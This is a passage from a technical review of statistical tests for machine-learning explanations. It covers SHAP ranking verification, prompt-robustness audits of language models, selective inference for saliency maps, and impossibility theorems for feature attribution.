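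The test tends to reject sooner when an effect is strong, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly it rejects. This is sensible because any effect becomes significant with unlimited draws, but the time to rejection still reflects the effect's size. They don't yet have a formal guarantee for these times.

On photographs of birds, they tested 14 concepts per image across eight vision-language models. The concepts the test found important agreed well with human annotations. The F1 score was 0.93 when the test kept one other concept fixed and 0.88 when it kept four fixed. However, the annotations record only whether a bird has a feature, such as an orange bill, and not whether a model used that feature to identify the bird.

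### Testing changes to a prompt

A language model usually samples its answers, so its output varies even when the prompt stays the same. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use this variation in place of a replacement distribution. They collect several answers to the original prompt and several to a changed one, and convert each answer into a numerical vector that represents its meaning. They then compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between the two groups, and get a p-value by shuffling the answers between the groups.

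The null hypothesis is that both prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers. Almost any change to a prompt shifts some word probabilities slightly, so this hypothesis is also nearly always false. In practice the test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores, and Rauba and colleagues interpret a large p-value as no detectable shift in meaning.

In their main example, they put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. Four medical roles should make little difference, while four others, such as comedian or child, should change the answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the 8 tests of medical roles was significant at the 5% level, but 5 of the 8 tests of other roles were. For seven smaller models, 7 of the 28 tests of medical roles were significant, as were 6 of the 28 tests of other roles.

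Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. The results are suggestive, but the significance levels come from 72 separate tests, apparently without the Bonferroni correction the study recommends. The researchers describe their work as mainly conceptual and ask for stronger empirical evidence.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) applies a similar permutation test to individual tokens. Its published code calculates the p-value as the share of 500 shuffles that match or exceed the real difference, without adding one as the IRT does. The p-value can therefore be exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

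### When the replacement distribution is an estimate

The theorems for SHAP-XRT and the CRT assume that the analyst knows the conditional distribution of the features, but with real data the analyst has to estimate it. Suppose the estimated distribution has the correct mean but only half the correct standard deviation. If the output rises with the feature and the distributions are roughly normal, a one-sided test at the 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis about 21% of the time. More draws don't help, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

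*Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) states a general version of this result for the CRT, in which the error in estimating the conditional distribution bounds the excess Type I error. The method reserves half of the target data for the test and uses the other half only to estimate the distribution.

Ordinary permutation is easier but forces the model to extrapolate, so *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) favours replacements that preserve the dependence between features. It cites a result that either a good conditional sampler or a good model is enough to detect irrelevant features. This helps with claims about the population, because a good model ignores features that are irrelevant there. But a test of one deployed network is about the model itself, so the model's accuracy can't make up for poor replacements.

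*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) instead models the conditional distribution with copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution. This approach suits tables of continuous measurements. For photographs and text, replacements still have to come from generative models, but the analyst can at least look at them, as Burns and colleagues did with the patch of sky.

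## Testing whether a ranking or a highlighted region is noise

Some researchers test a narrower claim, that an explanation reflects more than noise. The noise can come from the random sampling in SHAP and LIME or from the input itself, such as a brain scan. Interpreting an explanation is of little use if a second run or a second scan would not reproduce it. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling noise but not the noise in an existing scan.

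### Verifying a ranking after the run

Users often receive an explanation as a short list of top features, so the order can matter more than the exact scores. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker test whether the top of a ranking is correct, meaning that unlimited sampling would give the same order.

Suppose a run of SHAP on one house gives these scores, each with a standard error of 0.02:

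| Rank | Feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor area | 0.30 |
| 2 | Distance to a station | 0.24 |
| 3 | Age of the house | 0.22 |
| 4 | Garden size | 0.05 |

To verify that floor area ranks first, we test it against every other feature. When two scores have the same standard error $\sigma$ and no other score lies between their midpoint and the higher one, the p-value is

$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right].$$

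Floor area was tested only because it ranked first, and the factor of 2 corrects for that selection. Its p-value against distance to a station is 0.034, and its p-values against the other two features are smaller, so floor area passes at the 5% level. The procedure then tests the second rank. Distance against age gives a p-value of 0.48, so the procedure stops with one verified rank.

This needs no correction for the number of comparisons. If floor area does not truly rank first, some other feature has a true score at least as high, and the test against that feature alone has at most a 5% chance of rejecting. An earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) corrects for every pair of features (190 pairs for 20 features) and has less power.

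A separate procedure verifies the set of top $K$ features and ignores their order. With $K = 3$, the set passes because each of the three leading features has a p-value below 0.001 when compared with garden size. With $K = 2$, it fails because distance and age are too close to tell apart.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Basic Shapley sampling draws separate random subsets for each feature, so its scores are independent. KernelSHAP is faster, but it estimates all the scores in one regression from the same subsets, so they can be mildly correlated.

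Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. They took 30 inputs from each and ran both SHAP algorithms 50 times per input. At the 5% level, at most 4% of the runs on any input wrongly verified a ranking or set. At the 20% level, the highest error rate was 12%.

Each rate is the highest among 30 inputs, so it overstates the error rate for a typical input. If every run had a 5% chance of an error, the chance that each of the 30 inputs would have at most two errors in 50 runs would be about 1 in 100 million. The tests are therefore conservative, partly because a run that verifies nothing counts as error-free.

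Such runs were common on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features. On more than 25% of the inputs, the test could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one at that level and only two at the 20% level. The runs were too short to separate the top features, which may still have been important.

### Sampling until the top features settle

Sampling repeatedly until the test passes increases the risk of a false rejection with every extra test. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms intended to avoid this problem.

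StableSHAP starts with a small sample and tests the ranking. If two features are too close, it discards the data for both and draws a new sample for each, of size

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2),$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of a single sampled contribution and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the critical value, 1.96 at the 5% level. If the house scores came from 1,000 draws per feature, separating distance from age would take about 7,700 draws for each.

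Even that is optimistic, because the formula places the expected test statistic exactly at the critical value. If the true gap were 0.02, the new test would pass only about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer, such as 10%, but this raises the chance only to about 54%.

The algorithm needs fewer draws for features with a clear lead. For one person in the Adult census dataset, it never went beyond the initial 100 draws for marital status, the top feature.

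Discarding the old data makes each new test independent of the previous one, but independence alone does not keep the overall error rate at $\alpha$. For two equally important features, two independent tests at the 10% level have a 19% chance of at least one false rejection. In the experiments, the algorithm's error rate never exceeded $\alpha$ for any input, and the highest rates were 10% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20% at $\alpha = 0.2$.

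SPRT-SHAP keeps all the data and replaces the p-value with a likelihood ratio, following Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945. It accepts a ranking when the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the permitted rate of missed differences. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the ratio must reach 16. For floor area against distance, the ratio is about 4.8, so the algorithm would keep sampling even though the ordinary p-value is 0.034. At $\alpha = 0.1$, SPRT-SHAP did not finish ordering the top five features on any of the five datasets.

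Its justification also has a gap, because Wald's error bounds apply to two fixed hypotheses, but this ratio uses the scores that fit the data best. If two features had exactly equal true scores, the ratio would eventually pass any threshold if sampling never stopped. Limiting the number of samples reduces this risk, and the observed error rates were at most 8% at $\alpha = 0.2$.

LIME's standard software picks features one at a time, so Goldwasser and Hooker test each pick at level $\alpha/K$. The error rate again stayed below $\alpha$, but the method could not order the top five features on two of the five datasets.

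### A shift smaller than the noise

Comparing a change in an explanation with the variation between runs also helps show whether the change matters. Parv Patel made this comparison in the binning study mentioned earlier, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, which replaced each person's exact age in the Adult data with the midpoint of an age bin before passing it to a fixed random forest. The ratios in the table divide the shift in age's score by the typical difference between two runs on unchanged data.

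| Age bins | SHAP ratio | SHAP p-value | LIME ratio | LIME p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | < 0.001 | 3.2 | < 0.001 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | < 0.001 | 0.59 | < 0.001 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | < 0.001 | 0.06 | < 0.001 |
| 3, equal counts | 17 | < 0.001 | 1.15 | 0.002 |
| 5, equal counts | 9.9 | < 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.681 |
| 10, equal counts | 2.4 | < 0.001 | 0.10 | < 0.001 |

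SHAP's p-value is below 0.001 in every row, but the median shift ranges from about 5% of the total attribution with three equal-width bins to 0.3% with ten equal-count bins. A 5% shift could reorder features in the middle of a ranking, while a 0.3% shift would hardly ever matter.

LIME's p-values can be misleading. With ten equal-width bins, the p-value is below 0.001 because the shift is significantly *smaller* than the noise, but a reader who saw only the p-value would probably conclude that the shift was larger.

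Binning can affect LIME even when the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, which removes much of the sampling noise from the shift, whereas the baseline for comparison comes from runs with different draws. The ratio also depends on the number of perturbed inputs, which was 5,000 here. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of that number, so at a ratio of 0.06 a user would need nearly 300 times as many perturbed inputs to reduce the noise to the size of the shift.

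Part of SHAP's larger shifts may reflect a real change in the model's output rather than a fault in SHAP, because with three bins, the age the model received differed from the person's real age by 6.4 years on average. However, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

### Testing a region on the image that suggested it

Saliency maps give every pixel in an image a score, and analysts often highlight the pixels above some threshold as the part of the image that matters. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, test whether such a region contains a real signal or just noise in the image.

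The network selected the highlighted region by processing the image's pixels. An ordinary test comparing the region's brightness with that of the other pixels ignores this selection.

Suppose an image of 100 pixels contains only standard normal noise, and a map highlights the ten brightest. Those ten average about 1.7, and the rest average about −0.2. An ordinary z-test comparing the two groups would give a p-value of about 0.00000001, although the image contains no signal. Real saliency maps don't select the brightest pixels so directly, but a network trained to find bright tumours is likely to highlight bright patches of noise. Choosing a region and testing it on the same data is a mistake that statisticians call double dipping.

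Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) explain in *si4onnx* why the usual remedies don't help. An analyst can't use one half of a single image to choose the region and the other half to test it. A Bonferroni correction has to cover every region the network could have highlighted. An image with 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible regions, so the ordinary p-value would have to be below about $4 \times 10^{-79}$. Shuffling the pixels can also fail, because a few very bright pixels may produce a highlighted region in the shuffled images too.

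Miwa and colleagues raise a similar objection to Burns and colleagues' replacement tests, in which a person or an object detector used the image itself to choose which patches to test. The objection is fair because the null hypothesis requires a patch to behave like a random draw from the replacement distribution, and a patch picked for its unusual contents no longer does.

### Accounting for the network's choice

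Selective inference keeps the ordinary test statistic but compares it only with its values on images where the network would highlight exactly the same region.

Miwa and colleagues treat an image as an unknown true signal $s$ plus Gaussian noise of known variance. They compare the highlighted region $M$ with the same region in a reference image, such as a healthy person's brain scan. The null hypothesis is that the true averages are equal:

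$$H_0: \; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i^{\mathrm{ref}} .$$

The test has four steps:

1. Compute the observed difference $z_{\mathrm{obs}}$ between the two averages.
2. Hold fixed everything in the two images that is independent of this difference. Only one number, $z$, can now vary. Raising it brightens the region in the patient's scan and darkens it equally in the reference.
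3. Find the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of all values of $z$ for which the network still highlights exactly $M$.
4. Compute the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to that set:

$$p = \Pr\bigl(|Z| \ge |z_{\mathrm{obs}}| \,\big|\, Z \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr).$$

Step 3 is feasible for many complicated networks because they consist of piecewise linear operations, such as convolutions, ReLU and max pooling. Class activation mapping (CAM), the saliency method in this study, is also piecewise linear. It weights the network's last feature maps by their importance for the predicted class. As $z$ changes, each pixel's saliency therefore follows a series of straight segments, and it is easy to calculate where each segment crosses the threshold.

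For a small example, suppose that $z$ has a standard deviation of 1 and an observed value of 3. The saliency of one pixel is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5z - 1)$, the saliency of another is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2z - 0.4)$, and the threshold is 0.25. At $z = 3$ the saliencies are 0.5 and 0.2, so the map highlights only the first pixel. That pixel stays above the threshold as long as $z$ is at least 2.5, and the other stays below it until $z$ reaches 3.25. The set $\mathcal{Z}$ therefore runs from 2.5 to 3.25, and

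$$p = \frac{\Pr(3 \le Z < 3.25)}{\Pr(2.5 \le Z < 3.25)} \approx \frac{0.00077}{0.00563} \approx 0.14 .$$

An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.0027. Most of that apparent significance comes from the selection, because the map highlights this pixel by itself only when $z$ is already large.

In a real network, each layer passes on the interval of $z$ over which it stays linear, and the software moves from one interval to the next. A quicker version examines only the interval that contains the observed image. It still controls false positives but has less power, because it discards many images that would have produced the same highlighted region.

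*Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to shorten the full search without this loss. At any stage, the method calculates the smallest and largest p-values that the unsearched values of $z$ could still produce. If both are below 0.05, or both are above it, the search can stop.

### Error rates and brain scans

Miwa and colleagues generated 1,000 images of pure noise at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The selective test controlled the false positive rate at the 5% level, while the ordinary test's rate exceeded 5%. They then added a bright region to images of 256 pixels. At every signal strength, the selective test detected the region more often than the Bonferroni correction or the quicker one-interval version did.

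They also applied the test to brain scans, using a second null hypothesis as well, which states that the two images have the same true signal at every pixel in the region:

| Scan | Null hypothesis | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | equal averages | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Tumour | equal averages | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| No tumour | equal at every pixel | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Tumour | equal at every pixel | 0.00 | 0.0015 |

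Unlike the ordinary p-values, the selective ones separate the scans with a tumour from those without. But four examples can't establish an error rate, and neither null hypothesis is likely to be exactly true for the scans without a tumour, because healthy brains also differ from one another.

Vision transformers need a different calculation because their attention maps, which show how much weight the network gives each part of an image, are not piecewise linear. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) instead checks $z$ on a fine grid, with smaller steps where a pixel is close to the threshold. The p-values are approximate, but the test controlled false positives in simulations with up to 10,000 noise images per setting and networks of up to 12.7 million parameters.

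A permutation test that shuffled the pixels failed to control false positives in some of these settings. Shuffling is valid when the noise is independent across pixels, but it destroys any correlation between neighbouring pixels, which some of the simulated images had. Correlated features cause much the same problem in Mandel and Barnett's test.

The selective test also has a weakness, because it assumes Gaussian noise. The transformer study tried it with five other families of noise distributions. The error rate stayed close to its nominal level for three and fell below it for one, but seemed too high for a normal distribution with an added exponential component.

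Katsuoka and colleagues turned these methods into a Python package that automatically computes the intervals from a saved network. In 500 simulated noise images of 16 by 16 pixels, the selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The package limits the search to a finite range of $z$, but larger networks still require more computation because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth and width.

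### The null hypothesis is about pixels

The software lets an analyst compare the highlighted region with the rest of the image (as in the transformer study), with the pixels around it, or with the same region in a reference image. All three null hypotheses concern average brightness, and none involves the network's output. The network is used only to choose the region, so a significant result does not show that its prediction relied on that region.

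Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, emphasise that their guarantee holds however the network was trained. This is useful, but it means the test is equally valid for a network with random weights. If such a network happened to highlight a patch containing a tumour, the test could correctly reject the null hypothesis even though the network had learned nothing about tumours.

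The test can also miss a region that the network relied on. For example, a network might recognise an animal by stripes whose light and dark bars together have the same average brightness as the background. The null hypothesis of equal averages would then be true. Miwa and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel version of the test could detect the stripes, but it needs a suitable reference image.

Comparing a region with the rest of the image is rarely informative for ordinary photographs. The sky is usually brighter than the ground, so a highlighted patch of sky can differ significantly from the rest of the image regardless of what the network detects. If the image has little noise, almost any region would differ significantly from its surroundings.

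The test makes more sense when researchers are studying the signal itself. Nishino and colleagues apply it to electrical recordings of brain activity. Some images shown to a participant cause a brief change in voltage. They divide one second of data from 28 sensors into ten time windows, which gives a graph with 280 nodes, and train a network to distinguish recordings with the voltage change from those without it. The network's saliency map suggests where and when the change occurred.

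The test compares the average voltage in nodes with high saliency and nodes with low saliency. In the paper's examples, the selective p-value was small for a recording with a known voltage change and large for one without, while the ordinary p-value was small for both. The null hypothesis concerns whether the voltage really changed at those sensors and times, which is what a neuroscientist wants to know. The test does not show whether the network used those nodes, but an analyst can investigate that by changing their values and running the network again.

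## Why some attributions cannot reveal what a model does

For some attribution methods, using the attribution of a house's floor area to tell whether a network would predict a higher price if the house were slightly larger can be no better than guessing. This is true even if the attribution is exact and a test shows that it is more than noise. Many people would still conclude from a large positive attribution that the predicted price would rise.

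Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this by treating the interpretation of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis describes how the network behaves near one input, for example that adding up to 20 square metres would not raise the predicted price. The interpreter sees the attributions but not the network, and follows a rule such as rejecting the null hypothesis when the score is above 0.1. The test doesn't require any randomness, because the interpreter's uncertainty is about which of many possible networks produced the scores.

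### The theorem

A rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks for which the null hypothesis is true, that the rule doesn't reject it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all networks for which the null hypothesis is false, that the rule does reject it. One minus the specificity is therefore the worst-case Type I error rate, and the sensitivity is the worst-case power. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the names Type I and Type II the other way round.)

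Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects 5% of the time at random has a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.05. According to the theorem, no rule can improve on this kind of guessing:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$. If the method uses a reference distribution instead of a single baseline, the average prediction over that distribution replaces $f(x')$.

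Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sum of the attributions for each function. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, each feature's score comes only from its own function, and completeness fixes that score at $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove the one-feature case from completeness and the requirement that a feature with no influence gets a score of zero.

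The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with any difference from the baseline prediction. Neural networks easily meet this condition if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest.

A small example shows how the proof works. Let $t$ be the floor area, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the house in question is 1. A network with one or two ReLU units can compute each of these functions:

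| Model | Function | Change from $t=0$ to $t=1$ | Change from $t=1$ to $t=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.5)$ | 1 | 0 |
| C | $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.5)$ | 1 | −0.2 |
| D | $-\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.5)$ | 0 | 0.2 |

A complete and linear method gives floor area a score of 1 in models A, B and C, which also make the same prediction for this house. Suppose a rule rejects the hypothesis that a larger floor area would not raise the price with probability $p$ when the score is 1. Rejecting is correct for model A, so the sensitivity is at most $p$. It is an error for B and C, so the specificity is at most $1 - p$, and the two add up to at most 1. The argument still holds if we add the same functions of other features to all three models.

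### Random and trained networks

Models B and C look contrived, so it matters how often attributions mislead when the network isn't designed to make them misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyze the average case, where the model is random, and find that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

A simple calculation shows where such a number can come from. Suppose the function consists of $m$ straight segments of equal length between the baseline and the input, with independent normal slopes that average zero, and that the last segment continues past the input. The score depends on the sum of all $m$ slopes, but the effect of a small change depends only on the last one. The correlation between them is $1/\sqrt{m}$, and their signs disagree with probability

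$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

This is 25% for two segments, 33% for four and 47% for a hundred. In a smoother function, neighbouring slopes are similar, so the score is more reliable. Someone who sees only the score doesn't know how much the function bends between the baseline and the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the feature's difference from the baseline. Like SHAP, it is complete and linear. The tasks included recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome, and detecting whether a network relies on a spurious feature. Both methods often did little better than guessing, so the problem isn't limited to functions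 constructed to demonstrate it.

### Which methods the theorem covers

The four models also show how attribution methods in this field differ. All scores in the table are for $t = 1$, with a baseline of 0 where the method needs one.

| Method | Complete and linear? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | yes, for networks like these | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
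| LIME with on/off features | not complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, split rule (α = 1, β = 0) | not in general | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | not complete if there are biases | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient | not complete | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C-LIME, narrow width | not complete | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Shapley values meet both conditions when the values of the unknown features come from a fixed baseline or from draws that don't depend on the known features. If the draws do depend on the known features, the scores still add up, but part of one feature's effect can be attributed to a correlated feature.

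DeepLIFT is complete by design. Its scores depend on both the function and how the network computes it, so linearity can fail when hidden units mix features. In the proof's examples, the network can be built so that each hidden unit uses only one feature, and DeepLIFT then gives the same scores as the Shapley value.

The version of LIME with on/off features fails on the same examples as the Shapley value, even though LIME isn't complete and so the theorem doesn't cover it. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, switching feature $j$ off changes the output by exactly $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$, whatever the other features are. LIME's linear model then fits perfectly and, without a penalty term, its slopes equal these differences at any kernel width.

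The basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient times input in ReLU networks, is complete if the network has no biases. But without biases, a function of one feature can bend only at zero, so the network can't represent models B, C or D.

The gradient gets all four models right, but only because none of them changes slope near the input. Suppose a model has a slope of 1 up to $t = 1.01$ and a slope of −1 after that. The gradient at $t = 1$ is 1, yet the output at $t = 1.2$ is 0.18 lower than at $t = 1$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient succeeds in a small enough neighbourhood, but how small depends on the model, so the gradient can fail if the interpreter fixes the neighbourhood in advance.

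### A precise score of zero

Model D matters most for significance tests. Its complete score is exactly zero, the same as for a model that always returns zero, even though Model D's output rises with floor area near the input. More samples would make the estimate of the Shapley value more precise, but a value of zero still would not mean that floor area has no effect.

The same applies to DeepLIFT-nFBST, whose evidence for the null hypothesis concerns the difference from the baseline rather than the effect of a small change. If the sampled networks all resembled model D and their scores centred on zero, this evidence would be close to 1, although every network responded to floor area. If they all resembled model B, it would be close to 0, although none responded to a small change.

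Looking at more inputs doesn't necessarily help. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features whose values always form a point on a ring. One feature has a Shapley value of zero everywhere on the ring, although the function depends on it there. The Shapley calculation fills in unknown features with random draws, which produce points off the ring, and the function's values at those points cancel the feature's effect.

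Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that a small average absolute Shapley value does justify dropping a feature if the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately and computes the values on the shuffled data. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, an average of at most $\epsilon$ guarantees that some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$.

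The bound is weak unless $\epsilon$ is tiny. With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it guarantees only that the squared error is at most 0.1, which allows a typical deviation of up to about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that deviation to 0.1 requires $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The bound also applies to the error on the shuffled data, which can contain combinations of features that never occur. Still, it gives a small Shapley average a definite meaning for the trained network, unlike a small score at one input.

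### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the network on changed inputs. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help doesn't need an attribution if the bank can enter higher incomes into the network.

For one feature, this takes little computation. Suppose an applicant's scaled income could rise by up to 0.2, and the output changes by at most 5 per unit of income. If some increase raises the output by 0.1, then every income within 0.01 of that point raises it by at least 0.05. Ten queries spaced 0.02 apart are therefore enough to find such an effect. If income has no effect, all ten outputs equal the original one. Unlike a significance test, this check has no error rate, but it relies on the limit on the slope.

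The number of queries grows quickly when several features can change together. The same spacing would require $10^{10}$ queries for ten features. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse repeated queries in general, and in one of their settings about 20,000 are enough for ten features. Their formula assumes that the largest effect doesn't lie at the edge of the permitted range. At a corner of a ten-dimensional box, only 1/1,024 of the surrounding neighbourhood is inside the box, so random sampling could require about a thousand times as many queries.

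Queries also require access to the network, which someone who receives only an explanation doesn't have. Replacement tests such as the IRT need the same access, but they return a p-value, while a direct query returns only the change in output.

### How much the result rules out

The theorem shows only that no rule works for every network in a rich class, so it does not settle what an interpreter can learn about a simpler one. For smooth functions, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that a complete and linear method gives roughly the gradient times the difference from the baseline, provided that features the model ignores score zero and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores. The less the function curves, the smaller the error. Scores from such a method are therefore a good guide to how small changes in the input affect the output if the model is nearly linear between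 the baseline and the input.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out more generally how simple a function has to be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if, given the prediction at one input, it rules out some possible pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation that restricts the function only in a tiny neighbourhood still counts.

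Gradients are uninformative by this definition for differentiable functions in general, even if their slopes are bounded. They become informative if the rate at which the slope changes is also bounded. Suppose the slope at the input is 1 and changes by at most 4 per unit. Increasing the feature by $\delta$ then raises the output by at least $\delta - 2\delta^2$, which is positive for any $\delta$ between 0 and 0.5. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their slope jumps at corners.

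SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. It is uninformative even for sums of deep trees that each use one feature, although it exactly recovers each feature's contribution at the input. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, which is a problem for anyone hoping to understand a complicated network by collecting many of them.

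Günther and colleagues' definition is strict in requiring an explanation to rule out a pattern with certainty, which statistical tests never do. A Bayesian analyst could reply that functions that bend sharply just beside the input are possible but improbable. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. They say that explanations remain useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, unlike in a decision to refuse someone a loan.

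The theorem also concerns only how the output changes when a feature moves a finite distance from one input. It therefore does not cover Horel and Giesecke's test, which concerns the average squared slope of $f_0$, or SHAP-XRT, which tests whether revealing a feature changes the distribution of the output. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) studies inference for the Shapley values of the unknown regression function. A confidence interval for such a value can be valid, but it should not be read as a statement about what happens when the feature changes. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) similarly argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that papers should state which specific question an explanation method answers.

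Some researchers have instead tried to build methods that the theorem doesn't cover. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a language model's internal components, such as neurons and attention heads. They train it to keep a loss chosen by the user low when the lower-ranked components receive values from another input. Arora and colleagues point out that only the order of the scores matters, so completeness doesn't constrain them, and that their method directly optimises the task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had asked. Methods outside the theorem's conditions can still fail, as LIME's scores for models B and C show, but when a method has an explicit loss, its users can at least measure how badly it does.

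## Why global and instance verdicts differ on the same function

Many disagreements between significance tests come from estimation error, but tests can also reach opposite conclusions about a function we know exactly. One example is the earlier function from Liu and colleagues, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ standard normal. Its mean squared slope is $\tfrac12$, so $x$ is globally significant.

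### Four scores at three inputs

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The replacement p-value is the probability that a new draw of $x$ gives an output at least as high as the observed one.

| Score | $x = -1$ | $x = 0.1$ | $x = 2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | Would a small change in $x$ change the output? |
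| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | How far is the output from its value at the baseline? |
| Shapley value | −0.40 | −0.30 | 1.60 | How far is the output from the population average? |
| One-sided replacement p-value | 1 | 0.46 | 0.023 | How often would a random $x$ give an output this high? |

All four scores indicate an effect at $x = 2$. At $x = -1$, the gradient and the DeepLIFT score are zero, but the Shapley value is −0.40 because learning that $x$ is −1 lowers the expected output from 0.40 to 0. A replacement test for unusually low outputs would not detect this drop, because half of all draws also give an output of 0, so its p-value is 0.5.

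At $x = 0.1$, the gradient is as large as at $x = 2$, but the output is not unusual. The Shapley value there is negative, even though raising $x$ would raise the output. The Shapley value is zero at $x \approx 0.40$, where the gradient is 1.

The gradient can also be zero where a feature still affects the output. For $f(x) = x^2$, the slope at $x = 0$ is zero, yet moving $x$ by 0.5 in either direction raises the output by 0.25. The Shapley value at this point is −1, and a replacement test for low outputs gives the smallest possible p-value because almost every other $x$ gives a higher output. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 also gives a score of zero, but only because the input equals the baseline.

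"Local" can also refer to the values of the other features. In *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*, Gimenez and Zou (2019) call a feature a local null at an input if the outcome doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in its range when the other features are fixed at their values for that input. For example, a genetic variant might matter only in people without a second variant. The ReLU function has only one feature, $x$, so by this definition $x$ is relevant even at −1, where the function's gradient is zero.

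### From one input to the population

An effect at one input usually implies a global effect. Under Gimenez and Zou's definition, a globally irrelevant feature is irrelevant at every input, so a feature that matters at even one input is not globally irrelevant. The same holds for slopes if the slope changes continuously around that input and the population includes nearby inputs.

It is riskier to infer that a feature is globally irrelevant because its attributions are zero at individual inputs. Suppose a function is 0 below −1, rises to 1 between −1 and 1, and stays there, but no input in the data lies between −1 and 1. The slope is then zero at every input in the data, and so is the mean squared slope, although $x$ completely determines the output. Shapley values can mislead in the same way, as in the ring example. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect if its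 Shapley values are zero at every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur in the data.

These relations hold between true effects, but not between test results. In the eight-feature simulation, the t-test on all the data easily detected $x_6$, but nFBST did not find it significant for at least half of the individual inputs.

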